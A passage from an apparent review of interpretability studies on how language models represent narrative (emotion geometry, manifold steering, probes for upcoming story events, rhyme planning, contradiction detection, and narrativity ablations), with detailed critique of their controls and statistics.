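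Bigelow and colleagues report no ablations, so they have no evidence that Llama needs the directions they found. They also report no random-direction control for steering and no text-only baseline for the probes. The random-direction control matters because many random directions passed Danilov and colleagues' steering test, although the match with the map makes chance a less likely explanation here. Bigelow and colleagues also did not patch emotions from one story into another or look for the components that write and read them.

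The paper's own causal claim is limited to the ratings. According to the abstract, interventions on the representations "causally steer belief trajectories", with effects that the geometry can predict. The steering results support this claim if "belief" means Llama's answer to a direct question, but not if it has the stronger meaning the word suggests, a state that guides what the model does with the story.

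The paper acknowledges several other limits. The researchers chose the domains and concepts by hand. They treated each concept as a single unit that applies to the whole story, so the method cannot represent a scene in which the villain is delighted and the hero is terrified. They leave the role of these spaces in longer generated texts to future work. The experiments also used only one fairly small model, with compressed weights, and very short synthetic stories.

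### Steering along a curve

A companion study with several of the same researchers fills some of these gaps, but for weekdays and numbers instead of stories. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape of a curve in activation space affects the output. *Stories in Space* doesn't test this. It uses the distances on its maps to predict side effects, but its vectors push activations in straight lines, and it mentions steering that follows the map only as possible future work.

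The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The activations for the seven possible answers form a rough circle, with the days in order. Llama's output probabilities also form a rough circle, because when Friday is the most likely answer, Thursday and Saturday get most of the remaining probability. The researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activation for each day and another through the average outputs. They call such a curve a *manifold*, a general term for shapes that look flat up close. They did the same for months, letters and ages, but the curves for letters and ages have two ends because those sequences do not repeat.

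To move from Thursday to Sunday, ordinary steering follows the straight line between the two averages. On a perfect circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the middle of that line lies only

cos(3 × 180°/7) ≈ 0.22

from the centre, far from where the activation for any day lies. *Manifold steering* follows the curve instead, past Friday and Saturday. At each of 50 steps along either path, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted the corresponding activation at the last token and recorded the output probabilities.

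Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words that are not days were sometimes more likely than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post about the study, points out that the outputs along the curve could have been disorderly.

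The researchers measured how far each output p strayed from the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs:

−log Σ √(p_i q_i)

The sum runs over the possible answers, with one extra category for all other words. The measure is zero when p and q are identical. They added it up over the 50 steps of each path:

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
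| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line's total distance from natural outputs was 2.8 times the curve's, but for weekdays both totals are small. Dividing them by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap with natural outputs of 0.99 along the curve and 0.98 along the line. For ages, the figures are 0.90 and 0.76, a larger difference. A path that jumps directly from one day to another can score well on this measure because most of its steps are near natural outputs, so the order of the answers along the path is better evidence than the totals.

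The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they change. Manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components in which the researchers had fitted the curve and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Linear steering replaced the entire activation with an average, which erased everything specific to the prompt. That loss may explain some of the unnatural outputs. The jumps between distant days are harder to explain this way, since the erased part should contain little information about which day is the answer. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

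A second experiment ran in the opposite direction and avoided this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began from a straight line and could change only 32 components. It had no access to the activation curve, yet the paths it found bent towards that curve. The researchers scored the fit with a version of R², which is 1 for a path that lies exactly on the curve:

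| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight lines here ran through the same 64 components as the curve. For ages, the search recovered the curve only partly.

Like the study of stories, this one reports high correlations between distances in activations and outputs. When distances are measured along the two curves, the correlations are 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations, they fall to 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36. For letters and ages, however, the researchers supplied the order of the points when they fitted the curves, and that alone makes a high correlation likely. For example, if four points have gaps of 1, 2 and 1 along one curve and 2, 1 and 2 along the other, the gaps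 follow opposite patterns, but the six distances still correlate at 0.81 because points further apart in the sequence are further apart on both curves. With 91 ages the effect is much stronger. The steering experiments are therefore better evidence of a shared shape than these correlations.

An experiment with a grid comes closer to what a model has to do with a new story, because the structure existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed Llama a long random walk between neighbouring points. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations for the 25 words. Steering along one direction of the surface moved the predicted position up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moved it sideways. Since the arrangement was arbitrary, the shape must have formed while Llama processed the prompt.

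None of the experiments involves emotions or stories, and Wurgaft and colleagues explain why extending the work to emotions in stories would be difficult. In their tasks, the model outputs the same concept that the activation represents, such as "Friday". An emotion would affect a continuation less directly, over many words. They also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the model has almost finished computing its answer. They leave to future work the control of intermediate quantities, which a model computes in order to compute something else. The mood of a story would be one of these quantities if Llama uses it to write the next sentence.

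Weekdays also have an agreed order, so the researchers know what should appear halfway between Thursday and Sunday, but nobody knows what Llama should write halfway between fear and happiness. Researchers could use the valence-arousal model to predict this. A path around Russell's circle should pass through surprise, which is energetic but less unpleasant than fear, while a straight line should cut across the middle. A researcher could steer the lantern story along each path at the moment of rescue and have readers judge the continuations without knowing which path produced them.

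## Predicting and steering the next event in a story

The mood ratings in *Stories in Space* describe text that the model has already read. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for latent representations of events that a model had not yet written. They gave four open models the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each, saving the activations during writing. The models were OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (31 billion), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion).

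Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, then read each finished story and marked its main events. It found 23,355 in all, about 12 per story, and gave each event one or more of three labels:

- *internal*: a change within a character, such as a realisation or a decision
- *social*: a change between characters, such as a new alliance or a quarrel
- *world-state*: a change in the world around them, such as a journey or an injury

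In the lantern story, Samuel's fall would be a world-state event, and freeing the creatures could be both a social and a world-state event. The labels don't depend on the details of a plot, so researchers can use them to compare a space opera with a family drama.

Three people checked the marked events in 30 of OLMo's stories. A majority accepted 91.9% of these events as main events, compared with 28.6% of the minor actions and 4.9% of the descriptive passages that the researchers had mixed in. GPT-6 Sol's labels agreed with the majority's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 for internal events, 0.76 for social events and 0.85 for world-state events. Nobody checked the stories by the other three models.

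### Several events ahead

For each model, Jung and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the ends of events in 300 stories and tested them on 100 others. One set of probes predicted the labels of the next event, another set predicted the labels of the event after that, and so on.

Each probe's score is its *average precision*. For social events, all test cases are ranked from the highest probe output to the lowest. Each case where the next event is social contributes the share of social cases up to and including that case, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If the first and third of three cases are social, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. A probe that gives every case the same output has an average precision equal to the overall share of social events.

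The probes for the next event beat this constant score by 0.19 to 0.28, averaged over the three labels. The gains were statistically significant for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma. They shrank with distance, and in OLMo they fell from 0.229 for the next event to 0.141 for the second and 0.074 for the fifth.

A probe can score well on distant events without any information about them. Suppose that half the stories are about relationships and 60% of their events are social, while the other half are adventures with 15%. Overall, 37.5% of events are social. A probe that recognises only the kind of story will rank all the relationship stories first, where it finds 80% of the social events, so its average precision is

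0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.555

This is 0.18 above the constant score, no matter how far ahead the probe predicts. The kind of story can't explain all of the measured gains, because its contribution should not shrink as quickly as they did. The researchers could find out how much it does explain by shuffling the labels among the events within each story and retraining the probes.

### What a reader of the text could predict

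A probe that predicts the next event may only be picking up what a reader could guess from the text. For example, a reader who knows that two friends are about to meet after a betrayal can guess that the next event will be social. Jung and colleagues therefore compared their probes with text-only baselines, which saw the story up to the same character position.

They used Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. One predictor used a single vector for the whole story so far. The other split the story at the ends of events and averaged the vectors of the pieces. Linear probes then predicted the coming labels from these vectors, just as they had from the activations. The researchers also tried the last three sentences alone, though not as part of the main comparison. The table gives the average precision for the next event:

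| Model | Constant score | Last three sentences | Better of the two main text predictors | Activations | Gain over main text predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 0.081 |

The activations significantly outperformed both main text predictors in all four models. But the better text predictor achieved 57% to 81% of the activations' gain over the constant score, so most of what the probes recovered was also available from an ordinary summary of the text. In three models, predicting from the last three sentences worked slightly better than using either main predictor, which reduces the activations' advantage to 0.079 for OLMo, 0.034 for Qwen and 0.066 for Mistral.

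Beyond the next event, the activations had no significant advantage over the text predictors in any model. Their advantage for the second event ahead was between 0.008 and 0.027. For the sixth event in Gemma's stories, the better text predictor scored 0.043 higher than the activations. The finding that models carry information about events four or more steps away could therefore be explained by the probes detecting the story's genre, characters and unresolved conflicts from traces of its words.

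Even the advantage for the next event shows only that the writing model puts some of the text's information into a form that a linear probe can use, while the embedding model does not. It doesn't mean that the activations contain information the text lacks, because the model computes them from the text. Jung and colleagues say the same and note that stronger text predictors remain to be tested. Another language model's activations would be a good candidate. If Gemma's activations while reading OLMo's stories predicted OLMo's next event as well as OLMo's own did, the probes would be measuring general comprehension, not a plan specific to the writing model.

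Adjacent events were also close together, on average 344 characters apart, or perhaps four or five sentences. A model that has begun to set up a conversation could carry information about the next few sentences without representing an event as such.

### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues tested whether a direction that predicts events can also change them. They turned their probe for the next social event into a vector of length 1 and steered with it while the models wrote new stories. They measured the steering strength k in standard deviations of the activations along this vector at the end of a story's first event. They added the vector at one layer, at the last prompt token and every generated token. For each strength, OLMo wrote 100 stories with the vector added, 100 with it subtracted, 100 with a random vector and 100 with no steering. GPT-6 Sol labelled the events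 without being told the steering condition.

About 40% of the events in unsteered stories were social. Steering changed this share by the following numbers of percentage points (95% intervals in brackets):

| Strength k | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 (−2.1 to +7.0) | +1.1 (−3.0 to +5.2) |
| 2 | +1.6 (−2.9 to +6.1) | −2.4 (−6.2 to +1.4) |
| 4 | +5.9 (+0.8 to +11.0) | −5.6 (−10.5 to −0.7) |
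| 8 | +3.6 (−1.3 to +8.5) | −13.7 (−18.5 to −8.7) |
| 16 | +17.1 (+12.5 to +21.9) | −24.4 (−28.9 to −19.8) |
| 32 | +26.1 (+18.8 to +33.4) | −32.7 (−37.2 to −28.0) |

At strengths 16 and 32, the direction clearly affects what OLMo writes. But activations rarely lie more than two or three standard deviations from their average, so these strengths push them far outside their normal range. Within that range, the researchers found no significant effect, though there may be a small one. If the effect were proportional to strength, 17 points at strength 16 would mean about one point at strength 1, which is too small to detect with 100 stories.

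The random vector also lowered the social share, by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32, so about a quarter of the fall after subtracting the social vector may be a general effect of disturbing the model. The rise after adding the social vector can't have this cause, since the random vector lowered the share. However, Jung and colleagues tested only one random vector, and others might have had different effects.

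Adding the social vector at strength 32 also lowered the share of internal events by 16 points and the share of world-state events by 24 points. An event can have several labels, so an increase in social events doesn't have to reduce the others. The vector seems to change the general character of the story.

Quality suffered at the highest strength. Of the 100 stories generated with the vector added, GPT-6 Sol flagged 8 for disruptive repetition and 5 as degenerate (incoherent or off-task), and found no events in 7, with some overlap between these groups. The average number of events fell from 9.1 to 6.6, but the average number of social events rose from 3.7 to 4.8, so the drop in total events does not fully explain the rise in the social share. At strength 16, the stories with the vector added had none of these problems.

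The experiment does not show that OLMo normally uses this direction to choose its next event, and Jung and colleagues do not claim that it does. Since they added the vector at every token, they may have changed the sentence OLMo was writing rather than a plan for a later event. If the direction partly encodes that characters are interacting right now, adding it throughout will produce more conversations and quarrels, some of which will count as social events. Adding the vector only at the ends of events would be a better test of lookahead, as would comparing it with a vector that encodes the type of the event just finished.

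Decoding the next event well doesn't guarantee control over it. Gemma's probe for the next social event scored 0.673, almost the same as OLMo's 0.679, although social events were rarer in Gemma's stories. But in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering Gemma at strengths up to 4 had no clear effect. At strength 8, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the share of social events, and most of the stories were degenerate. At 16 and 32, all of them were. Gemma may still use the information, because the steering ruined the text before it could reveal anything about events.

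The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment because steering had worked on it in the pilot, and the main experiment's 100 random seeds included all 30 from the pilot. The main experiment therefore gives more precise estimates for OLMo but isn't an independent replication.

### From decoding a plan to testing one

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word isn't enough to call it planned. A model that always writes the same word makes its future easy to predict, but it plans nothing. They require two things of an internal representation of a future word or concept:

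- *forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word later
- *backward planning*: it also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word

Hanna and Ameisen tested a claim by Dong and colleagues, who had decoded from a model's activations which animal it would introduce into a story. They gave models the first sentence of a short children's story and asked for one more sentence with a new animal character. They used a probe with one hidden layer to predict, from the activations at the prompt's last token, which of the four most common animals would appear. In Llama 3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

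The researchers then took a second prompt that had led to a different animal and patched its last-token activations into the first prompt at every layer. If the animal depended on these activations, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the original animal remained in most cases.

The patch left the rest of the prompt intact, so a model could still infer a suitable animal from the first sentence. The patched activations may still normally contribute to the choice of animal, but the result shows that they don't fix it in advance. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the models had little need to plan. One continuation has "a small, curious fox" run into a garage, and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

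They did find planning in a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" only if the model will then write "accountant". Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always chose "a". To find the mechanism, the researchers used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In the larger models, features for the planned noun were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where the model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

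They also blocked the noun features from affecting other features, leaving only their direct effects on the output. These effects were much weaker, so the noun features work largely through intermediate ones, such as features that promote "a" or "an". This experiment comes closer to mechanistic validation than anything in the study of story events, but the planning extends only one word ahead.

### Rhymes and the end of the line

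Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, and they are easy to score because rhymes can be checked with a dictionary. Hanna and Ameisen cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and built the second line around it. Qwen3 showed less of this planning. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. The 14-billion-parameter version then used the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, compared with a success rate of about 60% in normal rhyming, which is evidence that it plans ahead.

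The test for backward planning used lines written with and without steering. The last word of each line was removed, and the steered model then completed both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the earlier words written under steering had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely.

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) asked where a model holds information about a couplet's rhyme when it starts the second line. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens before that word. In every size of Gemma 3, and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, these probes predicted the word better than probes on the first token of the second line. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

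Ma and Rui then patched. They took pairs of lines that differed in the last word, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". When they inserted an activation from the "fear" line at the last word, a model could continue with a line ending in "appear". They did the same at the line break. The table shows how often the other rhyme appeared when they patched all layers at one position:

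| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in all four models, but a patch there changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. The other three apparently get the rhyme from the line's last word each time they use it, so the copy at the line break has little effect.

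In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui also traced the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When they patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in early layers and lost its influence around layer 30. The line break gained influence around the same layer and peaked at layer 33, where patching it changed the rhyme in 63% of continuations (95% interval 48% to 78%).

Attention heads must carry the information between the two tokens. Ma and Rui looked for heads that attend from the line break to the last word and tested them by *path patching*. They replaced only the last word's activation, recorded the selected heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into a normal run. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to change the rhyme in 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the single-layer peak. Random sets of heads and the MLPs had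 no effect.

Ma and Rui identified the components that write the rhyme at the line break, but not those that read it. Their interval is so wide because they used only five pairs of lines. They did not test whether the rhyme shapes the words that lead up to it, so their result concerns forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

*What's the plan?* (2026) draws a more generous conclusion from related experiments. It reports signs of rhyme planning even in its smallest models, and stronger signs in larger and instruction-tuned models. The conclusions differ partly because of how planning is defined. According to Ma and Rui, the same work found that in most open models up to 30 billion parameters the rhyme information stays at the last word. Retrieving the rhyme from that word when it is needed could be called either planning or looking back.

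Researchers could apply Ma and Rui's method to story events by taking two stories that are about to continue with different types of event, patching the activation from the end of an event in one story into the other, and checking whether the next event changes type. Jung and colleagues mention localised patching as a way to test what their steering could not. Stories are harder to test than couplets because the model can express "a social event comes next" in many ways, and the clues to it are spread over the whole text rather than concentrated in one word.

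### Stories that contradict themselves

A model that tracks a story should also detect when a new event doesn't fit. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* with 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of readers. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but only one story establishes earlier that she is a vegetarian.

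In six models, a linear probe on activations at the end of the critical sentence distinguished contradictory from consistent stories with 80% to 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. By the end of the story, accuracy fell to 60% to 82%. When the researchers asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, most barely distinguished the two versions. Qwen2.5 7B gave the consistent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61, although the probe on its activations was right 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B separated them most, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61.

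The paired design controls well for wording in the critical sentence, which is the same in both versions. The earlier passage differs, and contradictory stories may share some feature of style there, such as heavy emphasis on a character trait. A probe placed just before the critical sentence would detect this, because it should do no better than guessing when no contradiction has occurred yet. De Langis and colleagues report probes only at the critical sentence and at the end. With 50 stories, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

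The probe may have detected surprise instead of contradiction, as the researchers acknowledge. All six models assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the contradictory version. In Llama 3.1 8B, this difference alone identified the contradictory stories with 88% accuracy, slightly better than the probe's 85%. A plot twist surprises a reader without contradicting anything, so separating surprise from contradiction would require a third version of each story in which the event is unexpected but possible.

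The lower probabilities show that the models use the earlier passage when they predict the critical sentence, but not that anything later in the model uses a signal that the story contradicts itself. De Langis and colleagues did not steer, ablate or patch the direction their probes found. One could test this by adding that direction at the end of a consistent story and checking whether the coherence rating falls. If the rating fell, the poor ratings would come from the signal fading before the model answers, rather than from an inability to use it.

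## Removing components that respond to narrative text

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ablated components of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that respond to *narrativity*, which is how much a text reads like a story. The models processed plain passages without being asked about narrativity, so this counts as a latent narrative finding. Narrativity is a broader property than mood, coming events or contradictions, and the studies of those three did not ablate any components.

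### Scoring passages and choosing components

The score follows a 2009 book by the narrative theorist David Herman:

narrativity = (agency + event sequencing + world building) / 3

Each part is scored from 1 to 5. Agency is high when one or two characters appear throughout the passage and experience what happens. Event sequencing is high when a reader could put "then" between the sentences. World building is high when the reader can picture the place. The lantern story should score high on all three, and a rental contract should score low.

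The passages come from a collection that Piper and Bagga (2025) describe in *NarraDetect*. Each passage is five sentences long. The collection covers 11 narrative genres, such as fairy tales and memoirs, and 7 non-narrative genres, such as contracts and Supreme Court decisions. Three trained literature students rated 394 of the passages. Liu and colleagues had three language models score another 13,530, used those scores to choose their components, and kept the human ratings for testing.

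For every passage, they recorded the average activation of each SAE feature and each *neuron* (one entry in an MLP's hidden vector), and the average length of each attention head's output vector. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each component's averages and the passages' narrativity scores, which is 1 if both put the passages in the same order. They put components with a correlation of at least 0.5 in the sets to be ablated.

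Heads and neurons in a set were ablated by setting their outputs to zero. For SAE features, the formula is

h′ = h − Σ z_j d_j

where z_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is its direction, and the sum runs over the selected features at that layer. The researchers did this at every layer and every token except the first, whose unusually long vector would have made the ablation damaging for reasons unrelated to stories.

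Choosing and testing components on the same passages would have let any peculiarity of those passages affect both the choice and the test. The language models that supplied the scores might also share biases with the models under study, such as classifying anything in the past tense as a story. The human ratings guard against both problems, but not against mistaking genre or format for narrativity, because the human-rated passages have the same genres and five-sentence format as the others.

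### Prediction gets worse on stories

In the first test, Liu and colleagues measured how much each ablation raised the *loss* on the 394 passages and correlated the increase with the human scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a passage. The table gives the correlations, with the average for ten random sets of the same size in brackets.

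| Components removed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features (695; 2,529; 1,211) | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Neurons (2,534; 3,470; 4,157) | 0.84 (−0.04) | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| Attention heads (2; 3; 28) | about 0 (0.06) | 0.13 (−0.06) | 0.27 (−0.06) |

Human scores cluster below 2 and above 4, so much of a high correlation can come from telling two groups apart. Suppose that a fraction p of the passages is narrative, and that the added loss is higher for all of them than for the rest but random within each group. The expected rank correlation is then

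3p(1 − p)

Dividing the 18 genres into 11 narrative and 7 non-narrative ones would alone give about 0.71. The SAE features exceed this value in all three models, so the added loss also reflects finer differences. The 0.65 for neurons in Gemma and Llama could come from the division alone.

Ablating attention heads had little effect, but the method was unlikely to find a larger one. It selected very few heads and measured only the length of each head's output, although vectors of equal length can carry quite different information. Ablating features of the residual stream also removes what heads and MLPs have already written there. Liu and colleagues accept that the larger effect of ablating SAE features doesn't show that the residual stream is more important than the other components.

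### Stories turn into explanations

For the second test, Gemma and Llama wrote texts for 900 prompts, half for a story and half for an explanation of the same topics, such as "a teacher" or "repairing a bicycle". GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to include. Two language models that had not helped to select the components scored the texts.

Removing the SAE features lowered agency by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for random sets. These averages include the explanations, so they understate the drop in the stories. Before the ablation, Gemma's stories averaged 3.80 for agency and its explanations 2.17, for a combined average of about 2.99. The ablation lowered that to 1.13. Since no text can score below 1, the stories must have averaged 1.25 or lower, well below the explanations before the ablation. By the same calculation, Llama's stories fell from 4.05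 to 1.77 or lower.

When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unaltered Llama wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. With the features most closely tied to agency removed, the model began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience" and then gave instructions. General damage to the model would normally cause a less specific change.

The ablation also caused some general damage. The share of texts that were nearly empty or very repetitive rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Gemma and from 8.1% to 14.1% in Llama, compared with about 7% in both models when random sets were ablated. When Liu and colleagues excluded every prompt that had produced such a text before or after the ablation, the SAE results changed by at most 0.11 points.

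Removing neurons had a smaller effect, lowering agency by 0.67 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama. Removing heads hardly differed from removing random ones.

### No separate controls for agency, events and world

Liu and colleagues also grouped the SAE features by the dimension each correlated with most and removed one group at a time. The table shows the effect on stories.

| Model and group removed | Agency | Events | World |
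|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: agency (1,016 features) | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma: events (549) | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
| Gemma: world (964) | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Llama: agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama: events (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama: world (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency group lowered agency more than any other measure, and removing the event group lowered event sequencing more than any other. But removing the agency group also lowered event sequencing more than removing the event group did. In Llama, the two groups are almost the same size, so the number of features can't explain this.

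Removing the world-building features lowered world building only half as much as removing the agency features did. Yet while Gemma was writing, the activity of the world-building features correlated at 0.89 with the world-building scores of its texts, higher than the 0.82 correlation between the agency features and agency. Going by the correlations alone, a researcher would have picked the wrong group as the most important for world building.

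### Story endings and other tests

If these features help a model understand stories, removing them should also lower its scores on comprehension tests. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, relative to removing random sets of the same size.

| Test | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Story endings, English | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| Story endings, Russian | −7.6 ± 2.3 | −0.7 ± 1.7 |
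| Story endings, Chinese | −5.0 ± 2.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |
| Story endings, Hindi | −5.3 ± 1.7 | −1.2 ± 1.4 |
| CosmosQA (questions about personal blog posts) | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial (faithful or invented replies) | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN (supported or unsupported replies) | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

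In XStoryCloze, the test of story endings, a model reads four sentences and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. After the ablation, Gemma still chose the right one 71% of the time and Llama 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models kept most of their ability to recognise a sensible ending, even though they had largely stopped writing stories.

In Gemma, features chosen on English passages also mattered for Russian, Chinese and Hindi, so they are unlikely to respond only to English words. In Llama, no significant effect appeared outside English. This difference may come from the SAEs rather than the models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two SAE collections that Liu and colleagues used. When a feature that responds to a single word was removed, Llama compensated almost at once, returning the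 word to near its previous rank among the predictions in 96% to 98% of cases. Removing features of Gemma's SAEs had more lasting effects.

OpenBookQA is the main check that the ablation did not simply make the models worse at everything. Removing the features lowered accuracy on it by only 0.5 points in both models. Gemma appears to gain 2.6 points relative to the random sets only because removing those sets lowered its accuracy more. The comparison with story endings is imperfect because the two tests are scored differently. On OpenBookQA, the model only has to choose a letter, while on story endings it has to give the whole correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, and the ablation had already made it worse at predicting such sentences.

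CosmosQA also requires a letter as the answer, so it is a fairer comparison, and the losses on it were much smaller. Results on FaithDial and BEGIN, which score whole replies in non-narrative text, changed little, so the scoring method can't be the only reason for the drop on story endings. The passages used to choose the features also include 976 artificial stories by the creators of the original English test, so the features may suit this kind of five-sentence story especially well.

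The last three tests in the table concern a theory that language models "hallucinate" by inventing stories to fill gaps in what they know. If the theory is right and these features are involved, removing them should improve all three scores. Only TruthfulQA improved, and Gemma's original score of 25.0% was barely above the 22.6% expected from guessing. The full comparison, including heads and neurons, has 54 results with no correction for multiple testing, so two or three should look significant by chance. The losses on English story endings are far too large to be due to chance. The gains on TruthfulQA and Gemma's loss on CosmosQA would not be significant after a correction.

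### The random sets removed less

All of these comparisons depend on the random sets, which match the selected ones in number but, as the paper describes them, not in activity. Removing an SAE feature with z_j = 0 changes nothing. GPT-2's SAEs have 32 active features per token at each of 12 layers, or 384 out of 393,216 in total. A random set of 695 features therefore removes, on average,

695 × 384 / 393,216 ≈ 0.7

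active features per token across the whole network. In Gemma, where about 100 features are active per layer, the figure is about 15 out of 2,600.

The selected features are probably much busier. If a feature is silent in a fraction q of the passages, those passages all tie for last place, and its rank correlation with narrativity can't exceed

√(1 − q³)

A feature must be active in at least 9% of the passages to reach 0.5. The random sets also include features that are rarely active.

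*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, ablating an SAE feature from the most frequently firing tenth typically changed the activation about four times as much as ablating one from the rarest tenth (14.76 against 3.60). In one comparison, a trained SAE's rare features had 0.68 times the effect of features from a partly random SAE. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activation, the ratio became 1.69, reversing the conclusion about which features had the larger effect.

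Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a better control in the same Gemma model. They ablated small sets of features and compared each with 20 random sets matched for size, frequency and strength of activation. In one task, the model had to learn from its prompt which label goes with which words. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Removing a few selected features can therefore have a much larger effect than removing matched random ones, but this result doesn't validate removing thousands of features at every layer.

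*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) directly matches the amount removed by adding random features to a control set until their combined contribution, Σ z_j d_j, has about the same length as that of the selected features. The two sets have to match at the individual tokens where the ablation acts. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) matched features on averages over short time windows, and the control features still had less activation at individual tokens.

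For narrativity, a random set of features with the same overall activity as the selected set would not be an adequate control. The selected features are by definition more active in stories, so removing them changes the activations of stories more than those of contracts. Even if the added loss depended only on the size of the change and not its direction, it would still rise with narrativity, and the science questions would be nearly unaffected because there would be little to remove. To exclude this explanation, researchers would have to match the amount removed from each passage, so that the random set takes as much from the lantern story, and as little from a contract, as the selected set does.

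A simpler control would be to ablate the components that Liu and colleagues found to be less active as narrativity rises, with correlations of −0.5 or below, which they did not do. Removing these components should hurt prediction of contracts more than of stories and should leave the agency of generated stories intact. If stories collapsed anyway, general damage would be the better explanation.

The comparison also uses only ten random sets, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the selected set has a larger effect than all ten. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that a few random sets happen to contain important neurons and do unusual harm, and it used 320 sets for some of its tests. The gaps in Gemma's and Llama's agency scores are so wide that more sets of the same kind would probably not close them. The lack of matching for activity is the more serious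 problem.

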